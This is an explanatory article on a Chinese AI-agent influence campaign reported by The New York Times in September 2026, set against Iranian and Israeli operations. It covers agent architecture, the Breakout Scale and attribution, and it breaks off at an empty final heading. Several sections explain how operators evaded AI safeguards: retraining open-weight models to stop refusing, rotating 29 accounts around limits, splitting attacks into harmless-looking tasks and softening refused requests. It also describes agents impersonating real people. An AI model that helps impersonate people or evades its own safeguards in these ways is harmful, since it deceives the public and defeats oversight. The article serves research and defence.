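# China's AI-agent influence campaign reported by The New York Times in September 2026

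## What is an influence operation, and what does an AI agent change?

An influence operation is an organised effort to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it. On social media its basic tool is the fake account, whose stated owner does not exist or does not control it. Governments, political parties and private firms all run such operations. China's best-known operation, Spamouflage, is a long-running pro-Beijing network of fake accounts that predates today's chatbots. In September 2026 The New York Times reported a newer Chinese campaign in which AI agents did most of the work, according to The Express Tribune's *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026). An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it carry out a series of tasks without a prompt for each.

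*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, gives an example of an influence operation. Someone opens a hundred accounts that appear to belong to ordinary citizens of a country, then uses them all to push the same political view for a week. The citizens are invented, and readers cannot tell who is really posting.

An influence operation conceals who is behind it, unlike open state media and other activities it resembles. Xinhua, China's state news agency, publishes under its own name, so readers can discount its reporting accordingly. Anthropic found Xinhua articles on a fake news site called Malaysia Pulse, which had removed the attribution and presented them as independent Malaysian reporting. Hiding the source in this way made the republished articles part of an influence operation.

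Advertisers also pay to persuade, but an ordinary advertisement is recognizable as one. Advertising agencies are not always so open. Anthropic traced about 70 fabricated news sites to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency. Ordinary advocates also coordinate, sometimes down to the wording, but they do it as themselves. This last distinction is the hardest to make in practice. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that a sudden burst of genuine grassroots activity can be hard to tell from coordinated AI accounts. In a mixed form called "cyborg" propaganda, real people use their own accounts to post AI-written material supplied by a central campaign, which hides who is behind it. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a more immediate risk than full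 automation.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" for groups of accounts that work together to mislead people about who they are. The term describes this conduct regardless of the message. Other definitions differ in what they include, which affects any comparison of numbers. Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026), in *InfoOps Bench*, count any intentional, coordinated activity by one state to influence opinion in another. This includes openly state-run outlets and diplomats' accounts, and their monitoring system collects roughly a million items a week. Hanhijärvi (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation*, uses a narrower definition, which requires false or consciously distorted information and an intention to cause harm. A network of fake accounts posting accurate complaints about rents might not meet that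 definition, but it would still be an influence operation in the sense used here.

### The stages of an operation

*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated social network to study AI-run campaigns and divides a campaign into ten phases, from reconnaissance to evaluation. Six stages are enough for most purposes: planning, making accounts, writing, posting, replying and measuring results. A commercial platform aimed at Malaysian voters, which Anthropic linked to an Istanbul technology company, shows what this work involves.

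The operators first profiled voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies from census and electoral data, and chose race, religion and royalty as the divisive issues to target. They then built up about a thousand fake accounts on X. Software "warmed up" each account by making it look real for a period before the campaign used it, and kept renewing its cookies and internet address to avoid detection. A language model reworked genuine Malaysian news stories, which were published under invented bylines and then shared and reposted by the fake accounts.

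Replying is harder for an operator than posting, because strangers' answers are unpredictable and a stock response reveals that the account is fake. By replying, a fake account can also build a relationship with a real person.

Operators can easily fool themselves or their clients when they measure results. The Malaysian platform had dashboards for likes and views, and the one for a senior official's account showed figures in the millions, which Anthropic could not verify. The same dashboard let the user set how many artificial views each target should receive, so the platform had generated at least some of what it counted.

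Even accurate counts do not measure persuasion. A post has to appear in someone's feed, that person has to notice it, and it has to change a belief. Olejnik and colleagues record these steps separately. In one of their designs, 1,000 operator accounts worked on 10,000 simulated users and had some recorded interaction with about half of them. Average trust in public institutions was about a third of a point lower on a ten-point scale than in a run without the operators. These figures depend on the simulation's assumptions and do not estimate effects on real people, but they illustrate how operators can reach many people while opinion shifts only slightly.

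### Scripted bots, chatbots and agents

A scripted bot is a program that follows fixed rules, such as posting a given sentence at nine o'clock or reposting everything from a particular account. One person can run thousands of them, but Olejnik and colleagues describe them as "repetitive, brittle, and poor at conversation". Platforms can look for them by checking for duplicated text and uniform posting rhythms. People hired to run accounts by hand write more plausibly, but they are slow and must be paid.

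A chatbot speeds those people up without replacing them. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a group of accounts that asked ChatGPT for social media content, code to automate logins, and help with extracting usernames and formatting worksheets. They also had it polish their internal work reports. The model did much of the work, but someone had to ask for each piece and decide how to use it.

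An agent takes over some of that deciding. It has a goal, a memory, and tools that let it act through an account. In the *IO Factory* simulation, the cycle runs roughly as follows. The agent receives a limited view of the platform, such as recent posts from accounts it follows and some search results. It picks one action from a permitted list, such as commenting, and the model writes the text. Other software checks the action, carries it out and records it. The next cycle starts from whatever has changed, including any reply, so the agent can respond without anyone having to foresee that reply or write a rule for it.

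A system is not an agent just because it uses a language model. One operator in Bangladesh, whose accounts Anthropic removed, used a script named "fake_news_3.py" that called Claude for fixed batches of 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image prompts. Claude wrote new text each time, but the script set the sequence of steps, so this was still a scripted system.

An earlier operation came closer to using an AI agent. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes an influence-for-hire business with more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook. The operator had Claude, rather than a person, decide whether each account should like, share, comment on or ignore a post, although the clients still set the political aims.

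Real operations mix these methods. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators typically combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and may use different models at different stages. Calling a campaign "AI-run" is therefore vague unless it is clear which stages the AI ran.

Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues offer a finer scale, with four levels:

1. People use AI to write, translate or vary messages.
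2. Accounts with distinct personas push a common line, with people still directing most of it.
3. Agents change messages or targets in response to engagement, under reduced supervision.
4. Agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals and share out the tasks among themselves.

They treat the fourth level as speculative. As of October 2026, they had found no clear evidence that fully autonomous "swarms" (coordinated groups of agents with lasting identities) were conducting influence operations at scale. This is compatible with press accounts of agents doing nearly every step of a campaign, since people may still have set its aims and chosen its targets.

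An agent mainly eases an old trade-off between scale, which operators could get with bots, and conversation, which required staff. It offers some of both and can keep an account active around the clock. It may also weaken a standard method of detection. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues point out that detectors generally look for accounts whose activity is too similar to be independent, and agents can vary their slang and posting times. None of this makes the message itself more convincing, and an agent still needs accounts that the platform has not removed.

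### Open-weight models

A language model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine what the model produces. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download the model, modify it and run it on their own machines.

News reports often use "open-source" loosely to describe open-weight models. Programmers use that term for software whose full source code anyone may read, change and pass on. The developer of an open-weight model may well withhold the training data and the code that produced the weights, or attach conditions to their use. The Express Tribune's phrase, "freely available", is even less precise, since it could also describe a free chatbot on a company's own servers. Where the model runs matters for an influence operation because Anthropic and OpenAI can see suspicious use of the models they host and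 ban the user, while a developer can't see how a copy is used on somebody else's computer.

### The Breakout Scale

Investigators need some way to say how far an operation got. The usual one is the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, then director of investigations at the research firm Graphika, proposed in 2020. It asks how far an operation has spread beyond its own accounts. Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* defines six categories:

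| Category | What puts an operation there |
|---|---|
| One | It stays in one community on one platform |
| Two | It reaches one community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| Three | It reaches several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Mainstream media amplify it |
| Five | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence |

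Publishing more does not by itself earn an operation a higher rating. The LKM network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages and used more than 250 fake commenting accounts to promote them, but Anthropic put it in Category Two because it found no sign that the material had spread beyond the network's own sites and accounts. Anthropic gave a Category Four rating to a Russian operation in the Central African Republic, where a local FM station broadcast the material daily and other news outlets carried it. That rating calls for some caution because the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, had reportedly created and funded the station, so part of the "breakout" was on a station the Russian side already owned.

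The scale is convenient because it needs only observable spread. As Brookings explains in a video interview with Nimmo, analysts can use it without measuring changes in the audience's behaviour. A high category therefore does not show that anyone changed their mind. A low category can also mislead. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits operations that seek virality and works less well for those that do not need wide exposure, such as the influence-for-hire business of 2025. The business's accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real users without anything going viral, and the operator was apparently seeking sustained contact. Agents are well suited to sustained contact, so this limitation matters more as agents become more common.

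### Attribution

Attribution is a judgement, made with a stated degree of confidence, about who ran an operation. Investigators usually start with the accounts and work outwards, and the evidence tends to get weaker as they go.

In the LKM case, the network's supposedly independent sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other on 11 September 2025, which pointed to coordination. Shared hosting let Anthropic connect the sites to a single operator account, which led it to the agency. Anthropic could not confirm which customers had commissioned the work, and it found no evidence that any government had directed it.

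Who benefits from an influence operation is weak evidence of who is behind it. The fake news from Bangladesh uniformly favoured one party, the Awami League, yet Anthropic found no proof that the party had directed or paid for it. OpenAI was similarly cautious when it compared a cluster of X accounts with an operation it had exposed earlier. It called the evidence "insufficient to conclusively establish a connection", but added that it reinforced the impression of linked activity amplifying Chinese influence efforts.

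The Express Tribune relays a description of those behind the Chinese campaign as "state-backed", a term that could cover many kinds of organization. Hanhijärvi's list of those involved in China's propaganda and disinformation abroad includes Communist Party bodies such as the United Front Work Department, ministries including the Ministry of State Security, the armed forces, and both public and private companies. Their exact roles are difficult to establish, and the size of the network complicates attribution.

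Chinese police are also involved in influence operations. In February 2026, OpenAI disclosed what Chinese operators call "cyber special operations", covert online work against critics and foreign targets. OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* reports that a user associated with Chinese law enforcement had tried to use ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. Leaked internal documents suggest that GoLaxy, a private technology company based in China, was using generative AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong, according to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025).

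"State-backed" could describe a ministry running its own accounts, a police bureau with a list of critics, or a company working under contract. These would differ in who gave the orders and how much the central government knew. Hiring a firm also helps the client conceal its role, because investigators may identify the firm without ever finding the contract.

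## What did The New York Times report about the Chinese campaign?

On 18 September 2026, The New York Times described influence operations from China, Iran and Israel in which AI agents ran fake accounts with little human involvement. The details below come only from other outlets' reports of that article. Those reports cover Iran and an Israeli company called IntelEye in some detail, but include only a few sentences about China. Much of what might seem specific to the Chinese campaign describes all the campaigns together.

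### Claims about all the campaigns

The fullest press report is The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026). It reports that the operators used Chinese "open-source" models to build hundreds of agents, which opened networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with material about politics and current events. The Jerusalem Post calls this material false information. The Express Tribune, which carried a story by the Turkish news agency Anadolu, mentions only "posts", so the Chinese accounts may not have spread falsehoods.

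The operators also got around the safeguards that are supposed to stop a model from helping with such work. The outlets describe this in four different ways:

- US officials said that developers had manipulated the models so that the agents could evade safeguards, according to The Jerusalem Post.
- The operators removed the safeguards, according to Edelson (2026), in *Especially Disturbing and Dangerous*, a Hebrew article for the Israeli news site Ynet.
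- The agents had no safeguards against opening fake accounts or posing as real people, according to Israelinfo's *NYT: China, Iran and Israel Are Building Autonomous Bot Armies* (2026), published in Russian.
- Officials said that someone had disabled the safeguards "in a number of cases", according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *US Intelligence Dismantles Iranian "AI Agent" Network on Social Media* (2026), published in Arabic.

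Al Bayan's wording is the narrowest. It allows for campaigns in which nobody disabled anything, and the Chinese campaign could be one of them.

The other claims about the campaigns as a group are just as hard to apply to a single one. "Hundreds of agents" might mean a hundred or so in each campaign, or several hundred working for Iran and a handful for China. The Chinese operators might have used all four platforms or only one. Security researchers called the campaigns relatively crude, but none of the press reports ranks them, so the Chinese one may have been more or less crude than the others.

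Operators in Iran and Israel also used Chinese models, so a Chinese model behind a fake account is not evidence that China ran the account.

### Claims about China alone

US officials and security researchers said the Chinese and Iranian efforts were state-backed, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026), which appears to be a repost from the Indian business site Moneycontrol. The Express Tribune adds that US intelligence agencies, technology companies and security researchers investigated the activity and traced it to state-backed actors.

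The press reports don't say how investigators traced the campaign or how confident they were. Investigators might call a campaign "state-backed" because they found a payment from a ministry or because they noticed a familiar pattern of internet addresses, and readers can't tell what kind of evidence the officials had.

The other claim is that China "experimented with the same basic approach". ChinaTechNews.com attributes this to officials and notes that details about the Chinese campaign were "more limited". Al Bayan also says US officials reported that China had tested the same methods. The close match suggests that the original article used some similarly tentative wording, but it is not independent confirmation because both outlets were working from that article.

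People don't usually call an established operation an "experiment", though an experiment can be large. The word fits poorly with Edelson's statement that China and Iran have begun running "completely autonomous" campaigns. It is safer to conclude that operators with some kind of state backing tried out AI agents on social media, to an unknown extent.

That reading also fits better with other evidence about Chinese operators. *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, an analysis by the contractor Two Six Technologies of inauthentic accounts on X between 2024 and 2026, found that Chinese and Russian operators were not widely adopting AI agents to create accounts. Each country consistently had between 5,000 and 11,000 active accounts, while the volume of posts fell by half. The company thought the operators were probably using AI to improve their content instead of producing more of it. A limited Chinese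 trial could easily have taken place without changing those totals, but they should have risen if many Chinese operators had switched to agents and used them to open accounts on X.

### What is unknown about the Chinese campaign

The press reports used here do not reliably establish the campaign's audience, messages, model, size, dates or responsible agency. A platform or government may have disclosed more elsewhere. The table gives the closest available information on each.

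| Missing detail | Closest information in the press reports |
|---|---|
| Audience | None for China; the Iranian campaign targeted Americans |
| Messages | "Politics and current events", for all the campaigns |
| Model | Chinese open-weight models, for all the campaigns |
| Size | "Hundreds" of agents, for all the campaigns |
| Dates | "Recent months", for all the campaigns |
| Responsible agency | "State-backed" |

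Some press reports seem to fill these gaps, but only by applying details of one campaign to another. The clearest example is Fialkov (2026), *DeepSeek's AI Agents*, a Hebrew article for the Israeli trade site People and Computers, which says the Chinese, Iranian and Israeli operators all used agents based on DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model. The Jerusalem Post, Al Bayan and ChinaTechNews.com connect DeepSeek only with IntelEye, so Fialkov may have generalized from IntelEye to all three operators. DeepSeek would be an unsurprising choice for a Chinese operator, but several other Chinese companies also publish suitable models.

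The ChinaTechNews.com headline, "AI agents created thousands of fake accounts. How Iran and China used them", could also mislead readers about the size of the Chinese campaign. The only operation in the article with thousands of accounts is IntelEye's, which was neither Iranian nor Chinese. The article gives no number of accounts for China.

Edelson reports a fear in Washington that someone will use the technology to sway Americans before the midterm elections in November 2026. That fear is about future use and does not show whom the Chinese accounts were addressing. The four platforms do not show this either, since people in many countries use them.

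Recent disclosures from OpenAI and Meta also do not fill the gaps in the Times report. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that it had banned accounts aimed mainly at US audiences, whose operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. That arrangement could fairly be called "state-backed", but the operators were using ChatGPT, which they reached through VPNs (services that disguise a user's location), and nothing connects them with the campaign in the Times. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published in August, has no case studies of networks from China.

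### The Iranian campaign

The officials chose to disclose details of the Iranian campaign. Its accounts posed as ordinary Americans living in major cities, posted memes and criticism of the Republican Party, and tagged journalists and politicians. They were active in the first half of 2026 and had nearly 80,000 followers, according to The Express Tribune.

Three weeks before the Times article, Meta had described a very similar operation, run from Iran and aimed at the United States. Meta had removed four Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts, and the Instagram accounts had about 79,400 followers. The operators posed as activists, students and graphic designers in cities such as Washington, San Diego and Atlanta, and used only US and Canadian internet addresses to hide their location. They wrote directly to prominent politicians and news outlets to propose collaborations, but none took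 place, according to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026).

These two descriptions appear to be of the same network, although none of the sources confirms it. If so, they differ on the use of AI, which is what made the Times article news. Meta's case study doesn't mention agents or Chinese models, and attributes only "some" of the content to AI. Axios judged that the tactics were not "especially novel". Thirty-five accounts also seem too few to need hundreds of agents, although the operators may have had many more accounts on X and TikTok, which Meta does not own.

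At least two explanations could reconcile the descriptions. US intelligence agencies may have seen the software that ran the accounts, while Meta saw mostly what the accounts did on its own platforms. Or people may have done more of the work than press reports of the Times article suggest. Officials described the Chinese campaign only as using the same basic approach as the Iranian one, so it is even less clear what the Chinese agents did.

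### IntelEye

IntelEye is the only operator in the press reports that has given its own account. Former employees of NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company, founded it in Tel Aviv. Its co-founder Maor Sellek told the Times that the company had bought 10,000 social media accounts and put agents built on DeepSeek in control of them. Only about 1,000 of the accounts worked, according to The Jerusalem Post. The agents commented on posts to boost engagement, which Sellek said had little success, and published material both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu ahead of Israel's elections.

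Sellek denied that this was an influence campaign. He called it "defensive research and testing", meant to show how people could misuse models with weak safeguards and to improve detection. He accepted that the company should have told the platforms about it, ChinaTechNews.com reports. Meta said it had found and removed most of the accounts, and described the activity as a coordinated effort to create inauthentic accounts on several platforms.

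Some of the evidence fits Sellek's explanation. The accounts promoted both sides of an argument, whereas a paying client would normally want only one side promoted. But a company developing such a service for sale might test it the same way, and posting on both sides is also a known way to inflame a dispute. Whatever the purpose, the agents joined a real election debate, and the Israelis who read their comments had not agreed to take part in an experiment.

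The Times also reported a second Israeli campaign by a private company, but press reports give few other details about it. Meta's August report includes an Israeli influence-for-hire network of more than 1,200 Facebook and Instagram accounts, which used AI to write comments automatically. Meta does not name IntelEye as the operator, and the countries it lists as targets include France, Togo and the United States but not Israel. The network therefore does not appear to match IntelEye's accounts, although the methods are similar.

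If IntelEye's figures are right and nine in ten of its purchased accounts didn't work, a headline count of "thousands" may greatly overstate how many accounts an operation can use.

### Were the campaigns the first of their kind?

Officials cited by The Jerusalem Post said this was one of the first times that agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage of an online influence campaign. The newspaper's headline made a stronger claim, calling the campaigns "first-of-their-kind". The Express Tribune made a weaker claim than the officials, describing this as "among the first known cases" of agents handling "nearly the entire process".

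These qualifications remove most of the headline's novelty. "Among the first" allows for earlier cases, and "known" allows for undetected ones. The claim also covers only Chinese models, so it excludes the influence-for-hire business that Anthropic exposed in 2025, which used an American model, Claude, to decide how each account should respond to a post. "Nearly" means that people may still have done part of the work.

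In the Ynet article, Edelson leaves out the qualifications and says countries are running completely autonomous campaigns "for the first time", with bots that no longer need a human operator. A few lines later, Edelson says the bots work "almost" without human involvement, which is close to what the officials reportedly claimed. Complete autonomy would be a historic change in how influence operations work.

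IntelEye's purchase of its accounts conflicts even with the officials' version, at least as The Jerusalem Post gives it, in which agents handled "every stage," starting with creating the fake accounts. According to Sellek, IntelEye paid for accounts that already existed, so at least one of the campaigns did not use agents from start to finish. The Express Tribune's phrase "nearly the entire process" is easier to reconcile with this, since buying accounts is one step among many.

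It is unknown whether the Chinese operators' agents opened their own accounts. If the operators bought accounts or reused some from earlier work, the Chinese campaign was not fully automated either. An operator who was only experimenting would have had good reason to do so, because registering accounts means getting past the platforms' checks on new users.

### How far to trust the officials

The evidence about the Chinese campaign comes from US officials and security researchers whom the press reports do not name. The two researchers the reports do name discussed the technology and are not quoted as having examined the Chinese accounts. Kyle Crichton of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology expected agent-led campaigns to become more common and said that agents could "blend in and look more like a human user". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explained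 why developers of open models have less power to stop misuse.

Of the three campaigns described in the press reports, the Chinese one has the weakest public evidence. Sellek has admitted the main facts about IntelEye, and Meta has confirmed that it removed IntelEye's accounts. Outsiders can compare the officials' description of the Iranian campaign with Meta's August report. For the Chinese campaign, no one has published a list of accounts or a sample post, and no one has admitted anything.

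The sources' anonymity is not a reason to dismiss the claim, because intelligence officials often can't speak openly without revealing how they learned something. They may also have access to communications that no platform or academic can see. Their reported claims were fairly restrained. Officials who wanted only to alarm people would be unlikely to say that China was experimenting, or that these were only among the first known cases. And if Meta's Iranian network is the one the Times described, the sources were accurate about its followers, disguises and politics, which is a modest reason to believe them about China.

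However, these officials work for a government that competes with China in AI, and they were speaking weeks before a national election. A story about Chinese models running propaganda supports the case for restricting those models, even if no one told it for that purpose. The officials might also sincerely overestimate how much the agents did alone, because accounts that post around the clock look much the same from outside whether an agent or a well-written script runs them.

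All seven press reports used here derive from the same Times article, so their agreement is not independent evidence for the story. Some of the wording that can be checked against a source is too strong. Al Bayan's headline says US intelligence dismantled the Iranian network, but the article beneath it describes no such action. The Jerusalem Post quotes Meta as saying that AI is now "embedded within automated systems" that distribute content with minimal human intervention. Meta wrote only that recent developments "suggest a transition" towards this, described the operators as "experimenting", and said in the same report that it had not yet seen hostile groups deploy agents "extensively at scale".

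## How can AI agents run fake accounts, and why use open-weight models?

Press reports of the Times article do not explain how the Chinese agents worked. The general design is well known, because researchers have built such systems in simulation and AI companies have caught operators building parts of them. The Chinese system may have differed from all of these.

### The parts of the system

A language model only takes in text and produces text. To run a fake account, it needs ordinary software that gives it the right text and acts on its output.

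The model acts through tools, which are small programs that open a page, run a search or submit a comment. It writes a request in a fixed format, and the software carries it out using an account's login. The operator chooses which tools to provide, so an agent without a tool for private messages cannot send them.

The system also needs a memory file for each persona, because the model retains nothing between sessions and could otherwise contradict what the account said earlier. The file records the persona's invented age, job, home town, opinions and writing style, along with what the account has posted and whom it has talked to. The software shows the relevant parts to the model in each session.

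Anthropic reported in September 2026 that some operators increasingly keep instructions in persistent memory files instead of typing a prompt for each task. It linked one such operation to the People's Mojahedin Organization, an Iranian opposition group in exile. The operators shared an agent whose files listed banned words, approved sources and rules for managing accounts, and it could keep producing content without a person directing each session. They also had it copy a real activist's style from about 8,400 of his Telegram posts, pose as him, and hold live conversations with his contacts.

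Finally, the agents share a goal, such as promoting a candidate, and some designs add a coordinator. In *IO Factory*, the simulation by Olejnik and colleagues, a "manager" agent with no public account reads summaries of the campaign's progress and sends private guidance to the agents that run accounts. If the results fall short, the campaign can return to an earlier phase.

### The loop

Each agent repeats the same steps. Suppose its persona is a retired teacher who worries about rents, and the operator wants to make a housing policy unpopular. The software gives the model the persona's file and a dozen recent posts. The model picks one post and writes a reply in the teacher's voice, which the software posts. Later, the software collects any likes and replies, adds them to the file and starts again.

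People still have work to do at every stage:

| Stage | What the agent can do | What a person still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up | Draft personas and plans | Choose the aim and the audience, pay for computers, arrange a supply of accounts |
| Reading | Search, follow discussions, pick out relevant posts | Define which topics and communities matter |
| Deciding | Choose whether to like, share, reply or do nothing | Set the permitted actions and their limits |
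| Posting | Write the text and submit it | Deal with lost accounts and broken tools |
| Checking | Count reactions and adjust the next message | Judge whether the campaign is achieving anything |

AI agents may take over some of this human work, and repairs seem the most likely. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware, then rebuilt it until those products no longer detected it. An agent that can do that could probably fix a tool that breaks when a website changes its layout.

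Judging success is harder to delegate to an agent, because the likes and views it can count do not show whether the campaign persuaded anyone.

### Autonomy over tasks and over aims

News reports call these agents "autonomous", which can mean two things. An agent has autonomy over tasks if it decides how to carry out an instruction, such as which post to answer and what to write. It has autonomy over aims if it also decides what the campaign is for, including whom to support and which country to address. The documented operations include many examples of autonomy over tasks but no clear example of autonomy over aims.

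The best measurements come from a hacking case described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). A group that Anthropic judged to be Chinese and state-sponsored used Claude to attack about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work of finding weaknesses, exploiting them and sorting the stolen data.

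People chose the targets. They also approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen passwords to get further into a network, and the final selection of data to take. Anthropic gave timings for two examples:

| Task | Claude's time | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a weakness | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes |
| Extracting data from a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes |

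If the low ends of these ranges go together, and the high ends do too, people accounted for only 3 to 5 percent of the time. Anthropic's estimate for the whole campaign was much higher, at 10 to 20 percent of the effort, perhaps because setting up the campaign took longer than supervising it. People needed only a few minutes to control whether the attack went ahead and what the group stole.

An influence operation could probably run with even less supervision than a hacking campaign, because mistakes matter less. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a discovery, so the hackers had to check its results. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous hacking. Social media comments don't need the same checking, because a comment with a wrong figure can still look like one written by a real person.

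Later hacking cases followed the same pattern. In 2026, Anthropic found groups of agents attacking several victims at once for hours or days with little supervision, while people still chose the targets, decided how to profit and reviewed the results. It also warned against treating autonomy as a measure of harm, because a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

The Malaysian platform shows that the number of accounts does not measure autonomy either. It managed about a thousand accounts, but much of the AI's work was in building the platform. The operators used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to make the dashboards, and Claude to build the voter-targeting system and the software that ran the accounts. Anthropic does not describe agents deciding what each account should do, so the network may not count as a swarm under the definitions of Schroeder,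 Lutscher and colleagues.

People also decided whom the Malaysian platform would help and harm. One request was for a million artificial views on the sitting prime minister's account. The operators produced dossiers of invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society organizations. They marketed the platform as "military-grade" and sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, but Anthropic found no evidence that they won it. Anthropic also did not find that the campaign had spread into authentic communities, so it rated the operation Category Two on the Breakout Scale.

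Some organizations keep people involved even when an agent could continue alone. The network linked to the People's Mojahedin had a committee that approved content and a formal review process that ran from correctors up to managers. Review makes sense for an organization with a political line to protect, because a single badly judged post can embarrass it, and the same would be true of a state agency. "Little human involvement" in the Chinese campaign could therefore still mean that an official read a sample of the posts every morning.

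### Coordination in simulated networks

A campaign needs its accounts to support one another, and researchers have used simulations to study whether agents can do this without a person directing them. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, built a small imitation of X with 50 agents, all running on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The researchers instructed ten agents to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, half of whom opposed the campaign's views, with profiles taken from real Twitter users during the 2020 US election. Each simulation lasted 50 rounds, and the researchers ran each version three times.

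In the first version, the ten campaign agents knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they reviewed their results every five rounds and proposed strategies, which a separate agent combined into a ranked list for all of them.

| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Shared strategy | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-shares that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% | – |
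| Comments that went to teammates | 48% | 63% | 65% | – |
| Similarity of posts (1 = the same) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Overlap in what they re-shared (1 = the same) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Re-shares by ordinary users, per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 | – |

Orlando and colleagues emphasize that knowing one's teammates worked almost as well as planning together. But even among agents that knew only their goal, 82 percent of re-shares went to one another's posts. Campaign agents made up a fifth of the network, so random re-sharing would have produced a figure of roughly 20 percent. An operator may need to do very little to coordinate its agents, because agents with the same instructions tend to find and promote each other's posts anyway.

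The experiment is weaker evidence that coordination emerges by itself. Orlando and colleagues write that the agents had no explicit guidelines for coordinating, but in their appendix they describe the second version's prompt as adding "explicit instructions for coordination". According to the same appendix, a random draw governed which actions were selected, so it is unclear how much of the behaviour the model chose. The network was also so small that the ten agents could soon run out of new teammates to follow and support.

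Better coordination did little to widen the audience. Ordinary users re-shared more of the campaign's posts, but they left about one comment for every three posts in each version. The mix of users who engaged did not become more varied either.

Olejnik and colleagues worked on a much larger scale. They ran each main campaign 13 times, each time alongside a matching run without the operators, and also did a run with 100,000 simulated civilians and 10,000 operators. The agents ran on Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google. Besides the campaign against trust in public institutions, the researchers tested one to increase both trust in Russia and support for eating insects. Both rose by about 0.13 points on a ten-point scale, compared with runs without the operators.

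When a simulated civilian saw a relevant post, the software used a formula to calculate how far to shift the civilian's opinion. It multiplied the post's persuasiveness, as scored by a language model, by the civilian's trust in the source, a discount for repetition and several other factors. The simulation is therefore a better test of whether agents can carry out a long campaign than of whether the campaign would persuade anyone.

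### What open weights change

The company that runs a hosted model can refuse an operator's requests, examine suspicious use and close accounts. All of these caused trouble for the operators that Anthropic caught. Claude refused some of the Malaysian operators' requests, including work on a document it identified as political defamation, and they had to negotiate milder wording. The fake-news operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to get around limits and detection. The Chinese hackers claimed to work for cybersecurity firms and split their attack into tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. This worked for a while, but the sustained activity eventually triggered detection and Anthropic banned their accounts.

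Running a downloaded model on the operator's own machine removes that oversight, and the developer can't withdraw the model. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (Olejnik, 2025) points out that hosted models can change or disappear, as GPT-4.5 did from OpenAI's service for programmers in July 2025. A downloaded copy stays the same for as long as the operator keeps it, which should also help keep a persona's voice consistent.

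An operator who has the weights can also train the model further until it mostly stops refusing harmful requests. This is possible because the model learned to refuse during training, and that behaviour depends on the same weights as everything else it learned. A hosted service may have separate filters that check requests and answers, but a downloaded copy comes without them. The alterations that The Jerusalem Post reported in the September campaigns may have been of this kind, but press reports do not describe them.

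For much of this work, though, refusals are a small obstacle. A model is unlikely to refuse to write a mild comment about rents if the request doesn't reveal its purpose. Even an openly deceptive request can succeed. In Kenya, an operator had Claude write batches of 50 posts, many praising the energy minister, and asked it to make them look like spontaneous comments from the public.

Secrecy is probably the greater attraction of open-weight models. Anthropic notes that a social media company usually sees an operation once its posts are circulating, whereas an AI company may see it while the operators are still choosing targets and writing material. Anthropic stopped several operations before they could build an audience. If those operators had run an open-weight model themselves, no AI company would have seen their preparations.

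Saving money is a weaker reason to use open-weight models. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that when the Chinese company Moonshot launched that model in October 2026, it charged $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million tokens of output. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes. At those prices, reading 3,000 tokens of context and writing a 100-token reply costs 0.7 cents, before any tokens the model spends on reasoning. A thousand accounts that each posted ten replies a day would cost about $70 a day, which an operator who can pay for a thousand usable accounts can afford.

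Open weights may also matter less to a Chinese state-backed operator than to most others. American AI companies ban such operators when they find them, but a Chinese company would probably be less willing to expose an operation its own government supported. The operator might therefore be fairly safe even using a model hosted by a Chinese company. Running the model privately would still keep the details from the company's staff.

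### Large and small models

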